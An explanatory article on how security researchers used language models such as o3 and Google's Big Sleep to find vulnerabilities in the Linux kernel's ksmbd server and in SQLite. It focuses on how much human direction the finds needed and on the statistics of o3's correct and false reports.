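# Expert-directed discovery of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and SQLite with language models

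## What is an expert-directed vulnerability discovery?

In an expert-directed vulnerability discovery, a language model reports a previously unknown security flaw in a program after a person has chosen the part of the code to search, the type of bug to look for, or a clue to start from. In one of the best-known examples, from 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. (An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a debugger, over many steps.) In another, from 2025, OpenAI's model o3 reported a flaw in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Both flaws were real and had escaped earlier searches. Both finds also depended on choices people made beforehand, and the more those choices had narrowed the search, the less impressive the finds are as the work of a model.

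The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. For example, a calendar program has a vulnerability if a stranger can use it to read the owner's appointments, but many bugs, such as printing the wrong weekday, don't meet this definition. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the program's maintainers do not yet know of it.

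The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities. Each one receives an identifier, the CVE ID, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The flaw o3 reported, for example, is CVE-2025-37899. Each identifier also has a record. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the record for a second SQLite flaw that involved Big Sleep, lists the affected versions (all those before 3.50.2), a short description, a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, the class of programming mistake and a credit for the finder. It contains very little about how anyone found the flaw, and its entry for "discovery" has only the word "UNKNOWN". To learn how a flaw was found, one has to rely on accounts by the people involved, and in three of the four main cases those people work for the company that built the tool.

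### From choosing a program to fixing the flaw

A discovery has six steps: choosing a program, choosing the code within it, naming a bug type or a clue, querying the model, checking the report and fixing the flaw. A person can take any of these steps, and software can too, with varying success.

People may choose a program to audit because many machines run it, because strangers can reach it over a network, or because they know it well. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan says he was already auditing ksmbd himself when o3 came out and decided to try the model on it. The Big Sleep team at Google Project Zero, the company's group for finding zero-days, picked SQLite after another team's entry in a government-run contest found a less serious bug there.

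The choice of code within the program depends partly on how much text the model can handle at once. Language models process text in tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A line of code such as "free(ptr);" might break into "free", "(", "ptr" and ");". By Heelan's figures, 3,300 lines of ksmbd code came to about 27,000 tokens and 12,000 lines to about 100,000, or roughly eight tokens a line. Every model has a context limit, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one query, including the code, any explanations of it and the instructions. If the limit were exactly 100,000 tokens, the 12,000 lines would fill it and leave no room for a question about them.

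Results also get worse as the context grows, even when everything fits, as Heelan mentions. The selection therefore has to be small enough for the model to handle well and still contain all the code needed to recognise the flaw. An expert can select the code by hand, a script can collect a function and everything it calls, or an agent can open files one by one as it searches.

The next part is the bug type or clue, and one type, the use-after-free, matters particularly for ksmbd. Programs borrow memory and release, or "free", it when they have finished. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already freed. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a program frees some memory when an error occurs, and a later line that logs the error still uses the old address. By then the memory may hold something else. The program may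 crash or leak data, and in bad cases an attacker can run their own code.

Such mistakes are harder to spot when a program does several things at once. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program, and a race between threads is a fault that depends on the order in which their steps run. MITRE's *CWE-362* gives the example of a bank account that holds 100. Two transfers, of 80 and of 1, arrive at the same time, and the code for each reads the balance as 100. One stores a new balance of 20, and the other then overwrites it with 99. The owner has sent 81 and still has 99, when only 19 should remain. A race can also lead to a use-after-free if one thread releases memory while another is still using it, as in the flaw that o3 reported in ksmbd.

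An expert can name a bug type in the instructions or give a more specific clue, such as a commit, which is a recorded change to a program's code. A commit that repairs a bug is a good hint that there may be similar bugs nearby. Security researchers call the search for these similar bugs variant analysis, and they call the commit an agent starts from the seed commit. A clue can also be a researcher's hunch about how two parts of a system interact. Without any clue, the model has to work out whether anything at all is wrong with the code. Google Project Zero judged in 2024 that language models of the time were better suited to variant analysis than to this kind of open-ended search.

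Heelan sent o3 text and got text back, without using any tools. Big Sleep works inside a harness, the software that feeds code to the model, runs tools for it and collects the results. With either setup, the same query can produce different answers, so researchers often repeat it in many independent attempts, called runs.

The search produces a report, a written claim that a particular flaw exists. Somebody then has to check whether the claim is true, a step called triage. The effort this takes varies a great deal with the flaw. If a certain input makes the program crash, software can feed in the input and watch for the crash, as Big Sleep's harness did. Races, which depend on the order of events, are harder to check. MITRE notes that testing a program from the outside will not detect a race with a very narrow timing window. A person then has to read the code and work out whether the order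 that triggers the flaw can occur.

Finally, the maintainers fix the flaw, usually after a private report and before the public learns of it. SQLite's developers fixed Big Sleep's 2024 bug on the day they received the report. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw found in 2026 with an AI scanner, was patched nine days after it was reported. Finders often propose a fix, and a model can help with that too. Heelan realised from one of o3's reports that his own fix for an earlier ksmbd flaw was incomplete.

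A vulnerability discovery is expert-directed if a person chose the region of code, the bug type or the clue before the model started its search, even if the model then did everything else. Naming only a program and leaving the rest to software does not count.

### Why ksmbd and SQLite are hard targets

SMB is a protocol for sharing files over a network, and ksmbd, a server for its third version, runs inside the Linux kernel. Kernel code has control over the whole machine, so a memory error there is more dangerous than in an ordinary program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD*, the developers put the operations that need speed, such as reading and writing files, in the kernel. They had a separate program outside the kernel handle user accounts and a group of remote calls with a long record of security bugs.

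ksmbd also uses many threads for speed. It starts a new thread for each client connection and passes each incoming command to a pool of worker threads, so it can process several commands at once, even from the same client. Anyone looking for races has to consider what happens when the steps of two paths through the code interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and nearly all of them are harmless.

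ksmbd is only one part of the Linux kernel. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports a count by Michael Larabel of the news site Phoronix that put version 7.2 at over 43 million lines. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technical writer sk checked the figure with four counting tools and got about 43.2 million lines across every file in the source tree. At eight tokens a line, that would be about 350 million tokens. A model with a context limit of one million tokens could take in less than a third of one percent of the kernel at once, so someone or something always has to choose which code it reads.

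SQLite is much smaller than the Linux kernel. It is a library that other programs build in to store data in a file and retrieve it with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. According to the SQLite developers' page on testing, the library had about 155,800 lines of code in a 2023 version, which is perhaps 1.3 million tokens by the same rough conversion. New vulnerabilities are hard to find because so many people and machines have already searched the code. The project has 590 times as much test code as library code. Its tests achieve full branch coverage of the core, meaning that they exercise both outcomes of every branch in the compiled code at least once. That figure excludes some extensions, which add optional features.

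Fuzzing means testing a program with very many generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer for a pocket calculator might enter "7 / 0", forty opening brackets, or a number a million digits long, and wait for a crash. Since 2014, the better fuzzers have also tracked which inputs make the program behave in a new way and built further inputs from those. For SQLite, the inputs are often database queries that are grammatical but nonsensical. The SQLite developers keep their own fuzzer running on about 16 processor cores, each testing about 400 cases a second, for a total of roughly 500 million a day (they also give a figure of a billion). Google has run a separate service, OSS-Fuzz, on SQLite and many other open-source projects since 2016. OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, but it occasionally finds one in newly added code. An undiscovered flaw is therefore most likely to be in a recent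 change or in code that the tests and fuzzers do not reach.

### Counting right and wrong reports

Suppose a file contains exactly one flaw, and a researcher gives it to a model in ten separate runs. In two runs the model reports the flaw; these reports are true positives. In three it reports a flaw that is not there, and these are false positives. In the remaining five it finds nothing wrong, although the flaw was there all along, so these runs are false negatives. (The three runs with a wrong report missed the real flaw as well. Heelan, however, uses "false negative" only for runs in which the model concludes that the code has no bug, and the five follow his usage.)

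Precision is the share of reports that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

The share of runs that find the flaw is lower than the precision, at 2 in 10. Precision affects how much time the researcher spends checking reports. If each report takes an hour to check, the researcher spends five hours and ends up with one flaw, since the two correct reports describe the same one. The share of successful runs affects how many times the researcher must repeat the query. With a 20% chance of success in each run, the chance that ten independent runs all miss is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one finds the flaw about 89% of the time. A model that usually fails can therefore still be useful to a researcher who is willing to run it many times and check its reports.

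Precision is also the easier of the two to measure, because someone only has to check every report. To count the misses, researchers must already know what the model should have found. They therefore like to test models first on flaws they have found themselves, and Heelan was running such a test when o3 reported the new flaw.

### The four main cases

Besides the two finds of 2024 and 2025, two others have a well-documented human starting point. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery of CVE-2025-6965 began with "limited indicators" from its threat analysts, who track attackers' activity. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the kernel flaw of that name to an observation by Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, who then followed it up with the AI scanner Xint Code. IT Brew (2024) gives the date on which Google published the first Big Sleep find.

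| Case | Date | Target | Starting clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Report to developers in early October 2024; publication on 1 November | SQLite | Recent commits |
| o3, 2025 | Publication in May 2025 | ksmbd, in the Linux kernel | A bug type: use-after-free |
| CVE-2025-6965 | Public on 27 June 2025; CVE record on 15 July | SQLite | Signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw |
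| Copy Fail, 2026 | Report to developers on 23 March 2026; public disclosure on 29 April | The Linux kernel's cryptographic code | An observation about how data from read-only files can reach that code |

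## What did Sean Heelan give o3, and what flaw did it report?

Sean Heelan began auditing ksmbd as a break from building tools around language models, but when o3 came out in the spring of 2025, he tried it on the bugs he had already found. He later published his instructions and a sample of the output, so readers can examine his contribution to the discovery item by item.

### The bug he used as a test

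Heelan tested o3 on CVE-2025-37778, which he calls the Kerberos authentication vulnerability (here, "the Kerberos bug"). The model had no part in its original discovery. His fix is dated 7 April 2025 in the Linux kernel's commit log, and o3 came out later that month.

Kerberos is a login system in which a central server confirms a user's identity. An SMB client logs in by sending a session-setup request, and Kerberos is one of the methods ksmbd accepts. After a successful login, ksmbd keeps a session object in memory. The session contains a pointer named sess->user, a variable that holds the memory address of a separate object with the user's details.

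A client that has already logged in can log in again on the same session. When this happened, ksmbd freed the old user object and called a function that was supposed to supply a new one. If the new login failed, that function could return without supplying one, and sess->user still held the address of the freed object (a dangling pointer). The function handling the whole request then used that pointer.

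All of this can happen in a single thread, without any unlucky timing. That is one reason for the severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025). The same record traces the bug to kernel version 5.15, released in 2021.

Heelan liked the bug as a test because attackers can reach that code over a network, and because finding it takes several steps. Someone reading the code has to work out how a session reaches the state where ksmbd frees the user object, notice that the login function can fail without replacing it, and find other code that uses the pointer afterwards. He didn't consider it very hard, though. He says he could explain the entire path to a colleague in ten minutes, and they would need to know little about the rest of the kernel.

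### What each query contained

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug finder, so he selected code using a rule that software could follow, rather than picking functions freely. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each SMB command. His rule was to take one handler and add every function it calls, directly or through other functions, to a call depth of 3. He applied it to the session-setup handler.

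The rule is mechanical, but Heelan set it up knowing the answer. He applied it to the handler that contained his bug, and he stopped at depth 3 because that was deep enough to bring in all the code one needs to recognise the bug. Software looking for an unknown bug would have to try every handler, and it would have no such reason to stop at 3. (A later tool, Slice, repeated the experiment with software choosing the code.)

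He also included the functions that read data from the network, parse a request, pick the handler and close the connection. He thought that without them o3 would have to guess how ksmbd sets up its data and would report more bugs that weren't there. The total came to about 3,300 lines. By his count, a person who read every ksmbd function on the path from an arriving packet to the Kerberos bug would read about the same amount, so o3 probably had very little irrelevant code to get through.

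Each query contained five files. One held the code, and another, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, briefly described the program. In it, Heelan explained that ksmbd has one part inside the kernel and one outside it, and that attackers can connect to the kernel part over a network. He told o3 to trust the outside part, which might return errors but not malicious answers. Security researchers call such assumptions about who may attack, and from where, a threat model. This one steered o3 away from reporting an attack that Heelan had ruled out.

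In the same file he mentioned that ksmbd starts new threads for connections and that "concurrent processing is possible". Unlike the Kerberos bug, the flaw o3 later reported requires concurrent processing, so the remark may have helped. The file does not include the crucial fact that two connections can share a session.

Heelan gave the bug type in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come with each query. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told o3 that it was an expert on kernel vulnerabilities and asked it to look for dangling pointers that lead to use-after-free bugs. This is close to a description of the Kerberos bug, and the title of his fix begins with "Fix dangling pointer". Someone without a particular bug in mind would have had to ask about many other types as well, or leave the type open.

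Most of the system prompt is about avoiding false positives. Heelan asked o3 to write down the path from where a request enters the program to where the bug occurs, and to work out how an attacker could satisfy every condition along it. He then asked it to check its own argument for contradictions and assumptions. If a suspected bug failed these checks, o3 had to say so and explain why. The prompt ends with "It is better to report no vulnerabilities than to report false positives or hypotheticals."

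Heelan hadn't run enough tests to know whether any of this helped, and he compares the system prompt to saying a prayer. Readers discussed this on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*. A commenter named mrlongroots thought that background information was very helpful, but that particular phrasings might work with one model and not with another.

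o3 had no tools. Heelan sent the query with llm, a command-line program by Simon Willison, and his harness repeated it 100 times and saved the answers. The model could not open another file, compile the code or test a suspicion. He had told it to ask if an important function was missing, but in an automatic run nobody was there to answer. The query therefore had to contain everything o3 needed from the start.

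With this set-up, o3 reported the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. Anyone who repeats the experiment may get somewhat different results, because the model's answers vary and the file of code may not be exactly the same. Heelan had deleted the original file by the time he wrote his post and had to generate it again. He believes the new file is effectively identical, but he has not repeated the runs with it.

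### All the command handlers at once

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the command handlers instead of one. The handlers are in a single file of about 9,000 lines, and with the connection code the context came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. He reasoned that if o3 could still find bugs in that much code, a bug finder could give it entire files rather than one handler at a time. He again did 100 runs.

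This made the search depend less on what Heelan knew about the Kerberos bug, since he no longer told o3 which handler contained it. He still chose the program, the file with the handlers and the accompanying connection code. He published only the prompts for the session-setup code, but he mentions no change to the instructions in his post, so o3 was presumably still looking for use-after-free bugs and had a description of ksmbd.

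o3 reported the Kerberos bug in only one of these runs. In the output of the others, however, Heelan found a report of a bug he had not known about. It concerned the same user object, but this time the mistake was in the logoff handler, which ends a session. Logging off is a separate command from session setup, so the smaller context would not have included that handler. The new bug, here "the logoff bug", became CVE-2025-37899.

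### How the logoff bug works

In version 3.0 and later of the protocol, an SMB client can attach a second connection to an existing session, for example to use two network links at once. This is called binding. Two threads, one for each connection, may then use the same session object, and through it the same user object, at the same time.

To share an object safely, programs often keep a reference count, which is the number of threads currently using the object. A thread adds one when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes, and the program frees the object only when the count reaches zero. ksmbd keeps a reference count for the session but not for the user object.

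o3's report describes what can go wrong if a client logs off on one connection while ksmbd is still working on a request from the other:

| Step | Thread for connection 1 | Thread for connection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Starts a request, such as writing to a file, and adds one to the session's reference count |
| 2 | Receives the logoff command and waits until connection 1 has no other requests running | Is still working on the write |
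| 3 | Frees the user object | Is still working on the write |
| 4 | | Looks up the user's details and reads freed memory |
| 5 | Clears the pointer | |

The wait in step 2 looks like a precaution against this problem, but it covers only the connection that received the logoff command. The handler also holds a lock, which keeps other threads out, while it marks the session as expired, but it releases the lock before it frees the user object.

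In step 5 the handler sets the pointer to NULL, a special value that means "no address". If the other thread reads the pointer only after that, it gets NULL, and trying to use that as an address can crash the kernel. o3 described this possibility too.

The flaw is not complicated once the pieces are put together, but they are in different parts of the code. o3 had to combine what happens at the start of a request, how the logoff handler waits, and which functions use the user object without any protection. Heelan writes that, as far as he knew, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a vulnerability of this nature. o3 also reported that the bug would let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but neither Heelan's post nor his fix demonstrates that.

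### Why his fix for the Kerberos bug was not enough

Heelan's April fix for the Kerberos bug had made ksmbd set sess->user to NULL after freeing the user object. This works as long as only one thread is involved. When a login fails, the function handling the request reads NULL instead of an outdated address, and it checks for NULL before continuing.

But the logoff handler also cleared the pointer after freeing the object, and it was still vulnerable. When Heelan read o3's report, he realised that his own fix had the same weakness. A thread working for another connection could use the object in the short time between ksmbd freeing it and clearing the pointer. Heelan had already made use of the fact that two connections can share a session with an earlier ksmbd bug, but he had not thought of it here.

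Heelan's replacement fix stops ksmbd from freeing the old user object when a client logs in again. Instead, ksmbd compares the user who has just logged in with the one already stored in the session. It refuses the login if they differ; otherwise it discards the new object and keeps the old one, so a thread on another connection can safely go on using it. The remaining weakness received its own identifier, and its entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), repeats Heelan's explanation of why clearing the pointer was not enough.

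Heelan then went back to the reports o3 had produced on the Kerberos bug. Some contained the same error he had made, but in others o3 had found that clearing the pointer would not be enough, because connections can share a session.

The sample report he published, *o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*, contains the error. o3 first suggested clearing the pointer, as Heelan had done. It then proposed, as a better fix, keeping the old user object until ksmbd had successfully created a new one. This would also have left the race in place, since a thread on the other connection might still be using the old object when ksmbd freed it.

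Heelan concludes that he would "in theory" have done a better job if he had used o3 to find and fix the Kerberos bug. But he adds that, with so many false reports, he probably would not have read each one carefully enough to spot the better solution. He was also rereading the reports after the logoff bug had shown him what to look for. Without that knowledge, he would have had two conflicting suggestions from the same model, and he already believed in the simpler one.

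Other people have found the simpler suggestion convincing too. *VulInstruct*, a paper on teaching language models to derive general security rules from past fixes, uses Heelan's April fix as a worked example. It derives the rule that a program should free memory and clear the pointer to it in one "atomic", or indivisible, operation. The April fix did this in two steps, which left a gap between them. Even an indivisible operation would not have been enough, because a thread that had already copied the address could still have used it afterwards. The paper appeared in November 2025, about six months after the replacement fix.

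### How people confirmed the logoff bug

The evidence for the logoff bug comes from reading code. o3 could not run anything, and Heelan's post shows no crash or test case. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that it is acceptable for a bug finder to produce 99% nonsense if there is some way to verify its results. Here Heelan did the verifying, having spent weeks or more with the program and learned how its sessions worked.

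He also wrote the fix, which deletes the four lines in the logoff handler that freed the user object and cleared the pointer. The object then presumably stays in memory until ksmbd discards the session, which does have a reference count. Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd, approved the change. The accompanying message has two sentences of reasoning and doesn't mention a crash. Older kernel versions also needed the change, and Kalashnikov (2025), in *[PATCH 6.1] ksmbd*, submitted it for version 6.1 in late November, half a year after the bug became public.

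Heelan's message gives a different example from o3's of how the race might arise. o3 had described an ordinary request, such as a write, on a second connection that already belonged to the session, while Heelan describes a second connection's request to join the session. Both can lead to the use of a freed user object. The different example suggests that Heelan thought the problem through himself rather than simply adopting the model's account.

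The public vulnerability records add little to this. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, both repeat Heelan's message word for word and link to his post. They are evidence that the kernel developers accepted the bug as a vulnerability, but not that anybody tested it. According to OSV, the logoff bug goes back to the same commit as the Kerberos bug, so both had been in the kernel since version 5.15.

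On Hacker News, the commenter moyix pointed out that the kernel has a good detector for such mistakes, KASAN, which raises an alarm when kernel code touches memory it has already freed. An agent could test for them by sending requests to an unmodified copy of ksmbd until KASAN raised an alarm. For the logoff bug, the requests would also have to arrive at the right moment. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried this.

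There is no good evidence that anyone has triggered the race since. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-37899* lists public collections of files labelled "poc", for "proof of concept", which normally means a program that demonstrates a flaw, but the site classes the entries by the users ccss17 and vett3x as write-ups. The listing is poor evidence either way, because a language model wrote the site's descriptions, and the one for ccss17's copy of Heelan's files describes a flaw in Ollama, an unrelated program.

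Better support came in March 2026, when another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported the same gap that o3 had described ten months earlier. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* (2026), the logoff handler waits only for requests on its own connection, so ksmbd may free data that a request on a second connection is still using. Heelan's fix had protected the user object, but the object that holds a shared folder's settings was still exposed. The kernel developers accepted a fix within two weeks. Heelan's post had been public since May 2025 and may have influenced the model's report, so the two finds are not necessarily independent. Anthropic had not reproduced its flaw by running the code either.

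The case for the logoff bug is strong even without a crash, because the argument has only a few steps and anyone who can read the code can check them. A test would mainly show how often the harmful order of events occurs and how much damage it does, and the published severity scores disagree on both. *CVE-2025-37899*, a page by the Linux vendor Red Hat, lists the company's preliminary score of 4.7 out of 10, along with 7.8 from the National Vulnerability Database and 8.8 from the CVE Program. Red Hat assumes that an attacker already needs access to the machine, that the bug is hard to trigger, and that the worst result is a crash. The CVE Program's score is based on an attack over the network that is easy to carry out and can also expose or change data. Red Hat's first assumption seems doubtful because ksmbd exists to serve other machines over a network, but a race that depends on such a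 short interval may well be hard to trigger.

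## How often was o3 right in Heelan's runs?

o3's report of the logoff bug was correct, but most of its reports were false, and most of its runs missed the bug that Heelan was using as a test. For comparison, he also ran two of Anthropic's Claude models 100 times each on the session-setup code.

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the Kerberos bug |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
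| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Session setup, about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | All handlers, about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

These results are from 2025, and newer models have replaced all three models. *SoK*, a survey of what language models have achieved in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them. Heelan's numbers are still the best evidence of how much searching and checking his discovery took.

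### Why the counts add up to 102

In 100 runs on the session-setup code, o3 reported the Kerberos bug in 8 and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. Heelan writes that "the remaining 28 reports are false positives". He doesn't explain why the three numbers add up to 102.

The first two numbers probably count runs, while the third counts reports. If 66 runs reported nothing, the other 34 must have produced 8 + 28 = 36 reports, which works if two of those runs each reported two bugs. The 28 could also be a mistake for 26. This hardly affects the conclusions, since 78% of the reports were false if there were 28 false ones, and 76% if there were 26.

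o3 missed the Kerberos bug in 92 of 100 runs, including those that produced only false reports. In two-thirds of the runs it reported nothing, which was wrong because the bug was always there. Heelan's instruction to avoid false positives may also have prevented some correct reports, but we can't tell because he describes no runs without it.

Heelan also doesn't describe how he decided that a report was false. He knew the code well and may have checked every claim, or he may have counted everything except the Kerberos bug as false. In the second case, the 28 reports counted as false would include any that described another real bug. For example, a script that checked only for the Kerberos bug would have marked o3's report of the logoff bug as wrong.

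### How many reports were false

In 100 runs on the session-setup code, o3 produced 36 reports, of which 28 (78%) were false. For someone who has just opened a report, that percentage is the chance that it is wrong. The rate looks much lower when counted per run, at about one false report for every four runs, which is useful for predicting how many false reports a given number of runs will produce.

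o3's precision was therefore 8 / 36, or 22%. Lbath and colleagues use precision to rate systems, and they call a system "capable" only if most of its results hold up. o3 fell well short of that in these runs.

For the larger input, Heelan gives no count of false reports, only a "signal to noise ratio of ~1:50", and he doesn't show how he got it. He may mean about 50 false reports for each correct one. In that case about 2% of the reports were correct, and the ratio was about 14 times worse than the 1 to 3.5 on the session-setup code. Or he may mean one correct report per 50 runs, which would fit if o3 reported the Kerberos bug once and the logoff bug once in 100 runs. The number of false reports would then be unknown.

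It is also unclear how many runs reported the logoff bug. Heelan writes that he found "a report" of it in the output of the runs that had not found the Kerberos bug. This suggests a single report, but he doesn't say whether he searched the rest of the output for others.

Others have since filled in the missing number in different ways. Willison wrote that o3 found the new bug in 1 of the 100 runs, which is a natural reading but more definite than Heelan's own words. CIRCL (2025), a computer security incident response centre in Luxembourg, lists in its vulnerability database a Telegram post that turned the ratio into a success rate of "~1 out of 50 runs". A commenter on Heelan's post thought the bug had come from the 28 false positives, but those belong to the session-setup runs, whose code did not include the logoff handler.

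A more serious gap in the evidence is that all the code Heelan gave the models contained a known bug, so his runs don't show how often o3 would report bugs in code that has none. Someone searching for unknown bugs would mostly be looking at such code. Suppose a program has 20 handlers, only one of them contains a bug, and o3 does as well on that one as it did on session setup. Suppose also that it makes 28 false reports per 100 runs on every handler, with or without a bug. After 100 runs on each handler, the researcher would have 8 correct reports and 560 false ones, and precision would drop from 22% to 1.4%.

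The real figure could be better or worse than that. o3 might report fewer bugs in code that has none, or more if it has been told to look for use-after-free bugs. Heelan could have tested this by running the same prompts on the code with the Kerberos bug fixed, although the race left behind by his first fix would have made the test imperfect.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, argues in *Needles and haystacks* that finding a known vulnerability again means little without a count of the false positives that came with it. Heelan gives that count for the session-setup runs but not for the larger runs, in which o3 found a new vulnerability.

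### Was o3 really better than the Claude models?

o3 found the bug in eight of 100 runs, which is too few successes to estimate its success rate precisely. If its true rate were 5% per run, it would still find the bug eight or more times in about 13% of 100-run experiments.

A confidence interval shows which true rates would fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice when successes are rare. For a success rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is

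(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of about 4% to 15% for its success rate. The interval is about 1% to 8.5% for Sonnet 3.7 and 0% to 3.7% for Sonnet 3.5, which never found the bug. For o3 on the larger input, it is about 0.2% to 5.4%.

Heelan concludes from o3's 8 successes and Sonnet 3.7's 3, in 100 runs each, that o3 was two to three times better on this test. However, the intervals for the two models overlap, and the difference could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 11 successes would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss, and a split of 8 to 3 or more uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which takes into account that each model had exactly 100 runs, gives 21% (p = 0.21). Researchers usually call a difference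 statistically significant only when this figure is below 5%.

o3 may well have been at least twice as good as Sonnet 3.7, but the experiment was too small to show it. If the true rates were 8% and 3%, an 80% chance of a significant result would require well over 300 runs of each model. The evidence that o3 was better than Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger. If those two models had been equally good, a split of 8 to 0 in either direction would have come up less than 1% of the time.

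The models may also have run under unequal conditions. In the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter KTibow suggested that Heelan had run Sonnet 3.7 without its "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason before it answers. Heelan had noticed that Sonnet's reports read like a work log while o3's read like finished bug reports, and KTibow's explanation was that Sonnet had to reason in the report itself. If so, some of the difference between the two models could come from the settings. Heelan doesn't say in his post which mode he used.

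o3's drop from 8 successes on the session-setup code to 1 on all the handlers has better support. Fisher's test gives p = 0.035, so a difference of this size would come up by chance about once in 29 experiments. That is decent evidence of a real drop, but not overwhelming. The reason for the drop is less certain. Heelan links it to the larger number of tokens, but the larger input also contained more code that could attract a report, whether correct or not. A run that reported the logoff bug and nothing else would count as a miss in this comparison.

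These calculations only account for luck between runs on a single bug, and bugs vary much more than runs do. Heelan had found several others in ksmbd and wrote that he would discuss o3's performance on all of them in a future post, but his blog does not seem to have had one by March 2026. He chose to write about this bug first because the runs on it had led to a new discovery, so o3's results on the others may have been less interesting. A rate of 8% is therefore a poor guess at how often o3 would have found a typical kernel bug.

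### How many runs a search would need

If each run has a chance p of finding a bug, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, one therefore needs

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. At o3's rate of 8% on the session-setup code, this comes to 36 runs. At its rate of 1% on all the handlers, it comes to 299.

These numbers are rough because the success rates behind them are uncertain. If the true rate on the session-setup code was between 4% and 15%, the number of runs needed is between 19 and about 70. The larger input could need anywhere from about 50 to about 1,700 runs, so its one success in 100 runs is not enough to plan a search with.

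By the same arithmetic, Heelan could easily have missed the logoff bug. If o3 had a 1% chance of reporting it in each run, there was a 37% chance that all 100 runs would miss it. With ten runs, which many people would consider a thorough test, that chance would have been about 90%. The Hacker News commenter iandanforth found the 100 runs the most interesting part of the post, because he had never been willing to use that much computation on most of his own problems.

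Heelan knew that the Kerberos bug existed, so he could have kept running o3 until it found the bug. Someone searching a new program does not know whether there is a bug to find. If 299 runs produce no correct report, the program may have no bug, or it may have one that the model almost never recognises.

### What it would cost to check the reports

Heelan doesn't say how long he spent reading o3's reports, but ten minutes each seems a reasonable guess for an expert who knows the program and only has to check whether one claim is true. That is the time he would need to explain the Kerberos bug to a colleague. Someone new to ksmbd would first have to learn how it handles sessions and connections, and might easily need an hour or more. False reports can also take longer than correct ones, because the reader has to find the step in the argument that fails, and that step may depend on code the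 report doesn't mention.

The following table shows how much checking each correct report would take. For the larger input, the 1:50 ratio is taken to mean 50 false reports for every correct one.

| | Session-setup code | All the handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to check for each correct one | 4.5 | 51 |
| Time at 10 minutes a report | 45 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| Time at 1 hour a report | 4.5 hours | 51 hours |

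Whether sorting the reports is worth the time depends on what else the person could do with it. Spread over 12,000 lines of code, 8.5 hours is about two and a half seconds a line, and nobody could audit kernel code that fast. At 51 hours it is 15 seconds a line, and an expert might prefer to read the code without a model. In the Hacker News thread, the commenter andix called 1:50 a great ratio for finding a needle in a haystack. Another commenter, Retr0id, noted that Heelan was well placed to sort the reports because he knew the program very well. Both could be right, because at the same ratio the sorting would take Heelan a day and a newcomer more than a week.

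Reaching a 95% chance of finding one particular bug takes more work. The 36 runs needed on the session-setup code would produce about 13 reports, ten of them false, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take a little over two hours. The 299 runs needed on the larger input might produce 150 to 300 false reports, depending on whether every 100 runs produce one correct report or two. Checking those false reports would take 25 to 50 hours at the same speed.

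Running o3 also costs money, but Heelan doesn't say how much. Going by his token counts, the 100 runs on session setup used about 2.7 million input tokens, and the 100 runs on all the handlers used about 10 million. He doesn't give the number of tokens o3 produced while working out its answers, which would add to the total. On Hacker News, Balooga mentioned an estimate of $3,000 to $30,000 for solving one puzzle from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, but wasn't sure it was comparable. That estimate is not much help here because it is for a different task.

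Checking reports remains a burden even when they are good. Willison quotes the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who was receiving more than one security report a day in 2026. The maintainer said their quality was higher than ever, but that he was working more than he ever had.

### When more runs help

Running a model more often makes it more likely to find a bug, but doesn't make its reports more reliable. If 100 runs on the session-setup code give 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, then 1,000 runs should give about 80 and 280, which is still a precision of 22%. The 80 correct reports all describe the same bug, so the researcher gains very little from any after the first, but spends ten times as long on false reports.

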